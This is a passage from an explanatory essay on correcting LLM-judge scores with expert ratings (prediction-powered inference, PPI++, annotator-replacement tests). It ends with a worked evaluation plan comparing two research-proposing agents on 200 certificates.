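Here n is the number of questions that experts rated (100) and N is the number that only the judge scored (2,000). The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

The benefit of using a judge depends mainly on how well its scores correlate with the experts'. The table shows how many expert ratings would give the same precision without a judge. It assumes a standard deviation of 2 for the experts' scores and 1 for the judge's, since judges tend to use less of the scale.

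| Correlation between judge and experts | 100 expert ratings plus the judge are worth | With the best weight on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 94 ratings | 104 ratings |
| 0.35 | 110 ratings | 113 ratings |
| 0.59 | 149 ratings | 150 ratings |
| 0.90 | 276 ratings | 438 ratings |

A judge with a correlation of 0.59, which *InsightPro* reports for GPT-6 Astra, reduces the number of expert ratings needed by about 50. With a correlation of 0.35, which no judge exceeded in Bao and colleagues' survey of scientists, the reduction is about ten. At 0.20, using the judge is worse than using expert ratings alone.

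The last column uses a refinement from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*. It starts from the experts' average and adds a weighted adjustment:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average over the large pool − judge's average on the rated sample)

A weight (λ) of 0 removes the judge's scores from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is the covariance between expert and judge scores, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's scores.

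The *PPI++* paper says that this weighting always improves on expert ratings alone, but its proof covers only large samples. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer has to estimate the weight from the same few expert ratings, which adds error. They show that, for normally distributed scores, the judge helps only if its correlation with the experts is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of rated questions. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 questions and 0.10 for 100.

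Small samples can also produce intervals that are too narrow. In Mani and colleagues' test on protein data with 20 labelled items, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the predictions correlated at 0.81 with the true values. They recommend *cross-fitting*, which uses half of the rated items to choose the weight and the other half to compute the estimate, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Cross-fitting raises the minimum correlation to 0.35 for 20 rated questions and 0.14 for 100.

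### Whether a judge can stand in for an expert

A developer might instead want to know whether a judge can take one expert's place on a panel. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this that needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether that person or the judge is closer to the remaining raters. Suppose the expert left out gives a question 8, the other two give it 5 and 6, and the judge gives it 6. The judge is closer, so it gets credit for that question. If they are equally close, both get credit. The test then compares how often each gets credit, with an allowance in the judge's favour because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points when the raters are experts. The judge beats a rater if its rate plus the allowance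 is significantly higher than the rater's, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters.

The 20-point allowance lets a judge pass even if it is somewhat worse than an expert. For example, if an expert did at least as well as the judge on 80% of items and the judge did at least as well as the expert on 68%, the judge could still pass, given enough items. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the ratings are for, and 20 points is a lot when they will be used to choose which experiments to run.

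Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. On a set of summaries that experts had rated, no model passed at first, but two did once the prompt included four rated examples. Developers may therefore be able to improve a judge by adding only a few expert ratings to the prompt, as long as they test it on items that aren't in the prompt.

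The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is impractical when the questions come from several fields. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, the judge passes if the rise in disagreement (1 minus alpha) is clearly below 10%. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The test often needed only about 100 items.

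This test means little when the human raters barely agree, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when alpha among the humans fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. The students who checked Lit2Test's judge had an alpha of 0.238, just above that minimum. Neither test can detect an error that the judge shares with all the experts, and the datasets in both studies did not include research questions.

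A judge could also pass as a typical rater while its average scores are wrong. For example, it could give one agent half a point too much, which is more than FirstResearch's lead over the next system. A developer who wants to compare agents therefore still has to correct the judge's averages.

### When a correction stops working

Expert ratings of one agent's questions may not be valid for correcting the judge's scores of another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points (confidence interval 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so one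 pair of error rates couldn't suit both. Using separate labelled sets and the weighted method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

A change of topic can have the same effect. The judge's J for Gemma's answers was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. A developer who measured a correction on questions about AI agents, like those in FirstResearch's benchmark, shouldn't use it for questions about proteins without new ratings.

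The share of sound questions may also change while the judge's error rates stay the same. In SoundnessBench, 58% of the proposals were high-soundness, but the average judge approved about 84%, or 26 points too many. Subtracting 26 points from the 80% approval rate in the earlier example would give 54%. The error-rate formula gives 34%, which is right if sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. In that case, subtracting 26 points corrects too little, because a batch with more unsound questions gives the judge more chances to approve one by mistake. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate formula for this reason. If experts have rated a random sample from the current batch, prediction-powered inference is usually safer because it doesn't assume that old error rates still apply.

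A new version of the judge is easier to deal with because the experts' ratings remain usable. The developer only has to run the new judge on the questions the experts have already rated and recalculate the correction. Fiedler notes that this works for both methods.

Optimising questions against the judge is harder to correct for because it changes how scores relate to merit. If an agent submits the highest-scoring of ten questions, a correction based on all ten would remove the judge's average error but leave the submitted question's score inflated. The experts therefore have to rate questions that went through the same selection or training as those the developer wants to assess.

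Correcting a suspected bias without expert ratings can make scores less useful. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that adjusting every score for length made it harder to identify the best summaries in a dataset where human raters also preferred longer ones. Extra length might be padding in one set of certificates and a proper description of the test in another, and only expert ratings can show which.

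### A plan for 200 certificates

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two agents, A and B, proposes better research questions. Each agent submits one certificate on each of 100 topics, 25 from each of four fields. Both agents submit their first certificate on a topic, or both submit the best of the same number of attempts. Before seeing any scores, the developer fixes the judge's version and prompt, and has experts who haven't seen the agents' gate write the rubric.

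*Code* checks all 200 certificates for anything with a definite answer:

- whether every field contains text;
- whether the cited papers exist;
- whether the falsifier is the same as in the first draft;
- whether the values to be tested cover the range named in the falsifier, if the certificate records both as numbers.

Certificates that fail stay in the comparison. Dropping them would help an agent that submits broken certificates on difficult topics.

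The judge, which comes from a different model family than either agent, gives each of the 200 certificates an overall score from 1 to 10 and a score for each criterion. It scores each certificate several times, and the developer averages the scores. It also compares the two certificates on each topic, in both orders.

For each of 50 topics, three expert researchers from the relevant field rate both certificates. Software picks the topics at random, 12 or 13 from each field, and hides which agent wrote each certificate. The researchers first read each question on its own and rate its novelty and importance. They then read the certificate, decide whether the test is sound and give an overall score on the judge's scale. This order keeps an impressive certificate from influencing their view of the question. At 15 minutes each, the 300 ratings take 75 hours.

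The developer shouldn't replace the random sample with the certificates that look most interesting, such as those on which the judge's verdicts conflict. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume that earlier results don't influence which items people rate. Experts should still read any question the developer plans to pursue, because a corrected average doesn't show how good an individual question is, but the developer should leave those extra ratings out of the average.

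Now suppose the judge scores agent A 0.6 points higher than B across all 100 topics. On the 50 topics that experts rated, the judge puts A ahead by 0.7 and the experts put it ahead by only 0.2. Each lead varies between topics with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the judge's and experts' leads correlate at 0.5. The best weight when the judge's average covers all 100 topics, including the rated ones, is then 0.5:

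corrected lead = 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = 0.15

| Source | Agent A's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 100 topics | 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.89 |
| Experts alone, 50 topics | 0.20 | −0.22 to 0.62 |
| Experts and judge combined | 0.15 | −0.24 to 0.54 |

The judge's scores alone would have put A clearly ahead, but the combined estimate doesn't show which agent is better. Using the judge also saved the experts little work. The combined estimate is about as precise as expert ratings on 57 topics would have been, because the judge added only 50 topics to those the experts had rated. With thousands of extra topics, it would have been about as precise as expert ratings on 67. For a batch of only 200 certificates, a developer with 150 hours of expert time available should have experts rate them all, which would narrow the interval to about 0.29 on either side of the estimate.

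The yes/no correction would be even less useful here. Suppose experts find 20 of agent A's 50 rated certificates sound, and the judge approves 18 of those 20 and 20 of the other 30. J is then 0.90 − 0.67 = 0.23, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.45. Because the correction divides by J, which is this uncertain, the developer should instead report the share the experts found sound, 40%.

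The 100 certificates with three ratings each are about enough for Omar and colleagues' replacement test. The test suits this plan because different experts rate different fields. It should resample whole topics, since two certificates on the same topic aren't independent.

Fiedler provides a checklist for reporting results of this kind. Adapted to this plan, the report would include

- the versions of the agents and the judge, the prompts, the rubric and the number of attempts behind each certificate;
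- the raw and corrected leads, the correction method and what the confidence intervals cover;
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each agent separately, with intervals, and the difference in J between the agents;
- agreement among the experts, and between the experts and the judge, for each criterion;
- the number of certificates that failed the code checks and the number of order-sensitive cases.

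If J is low or differs clearly between the agents, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.
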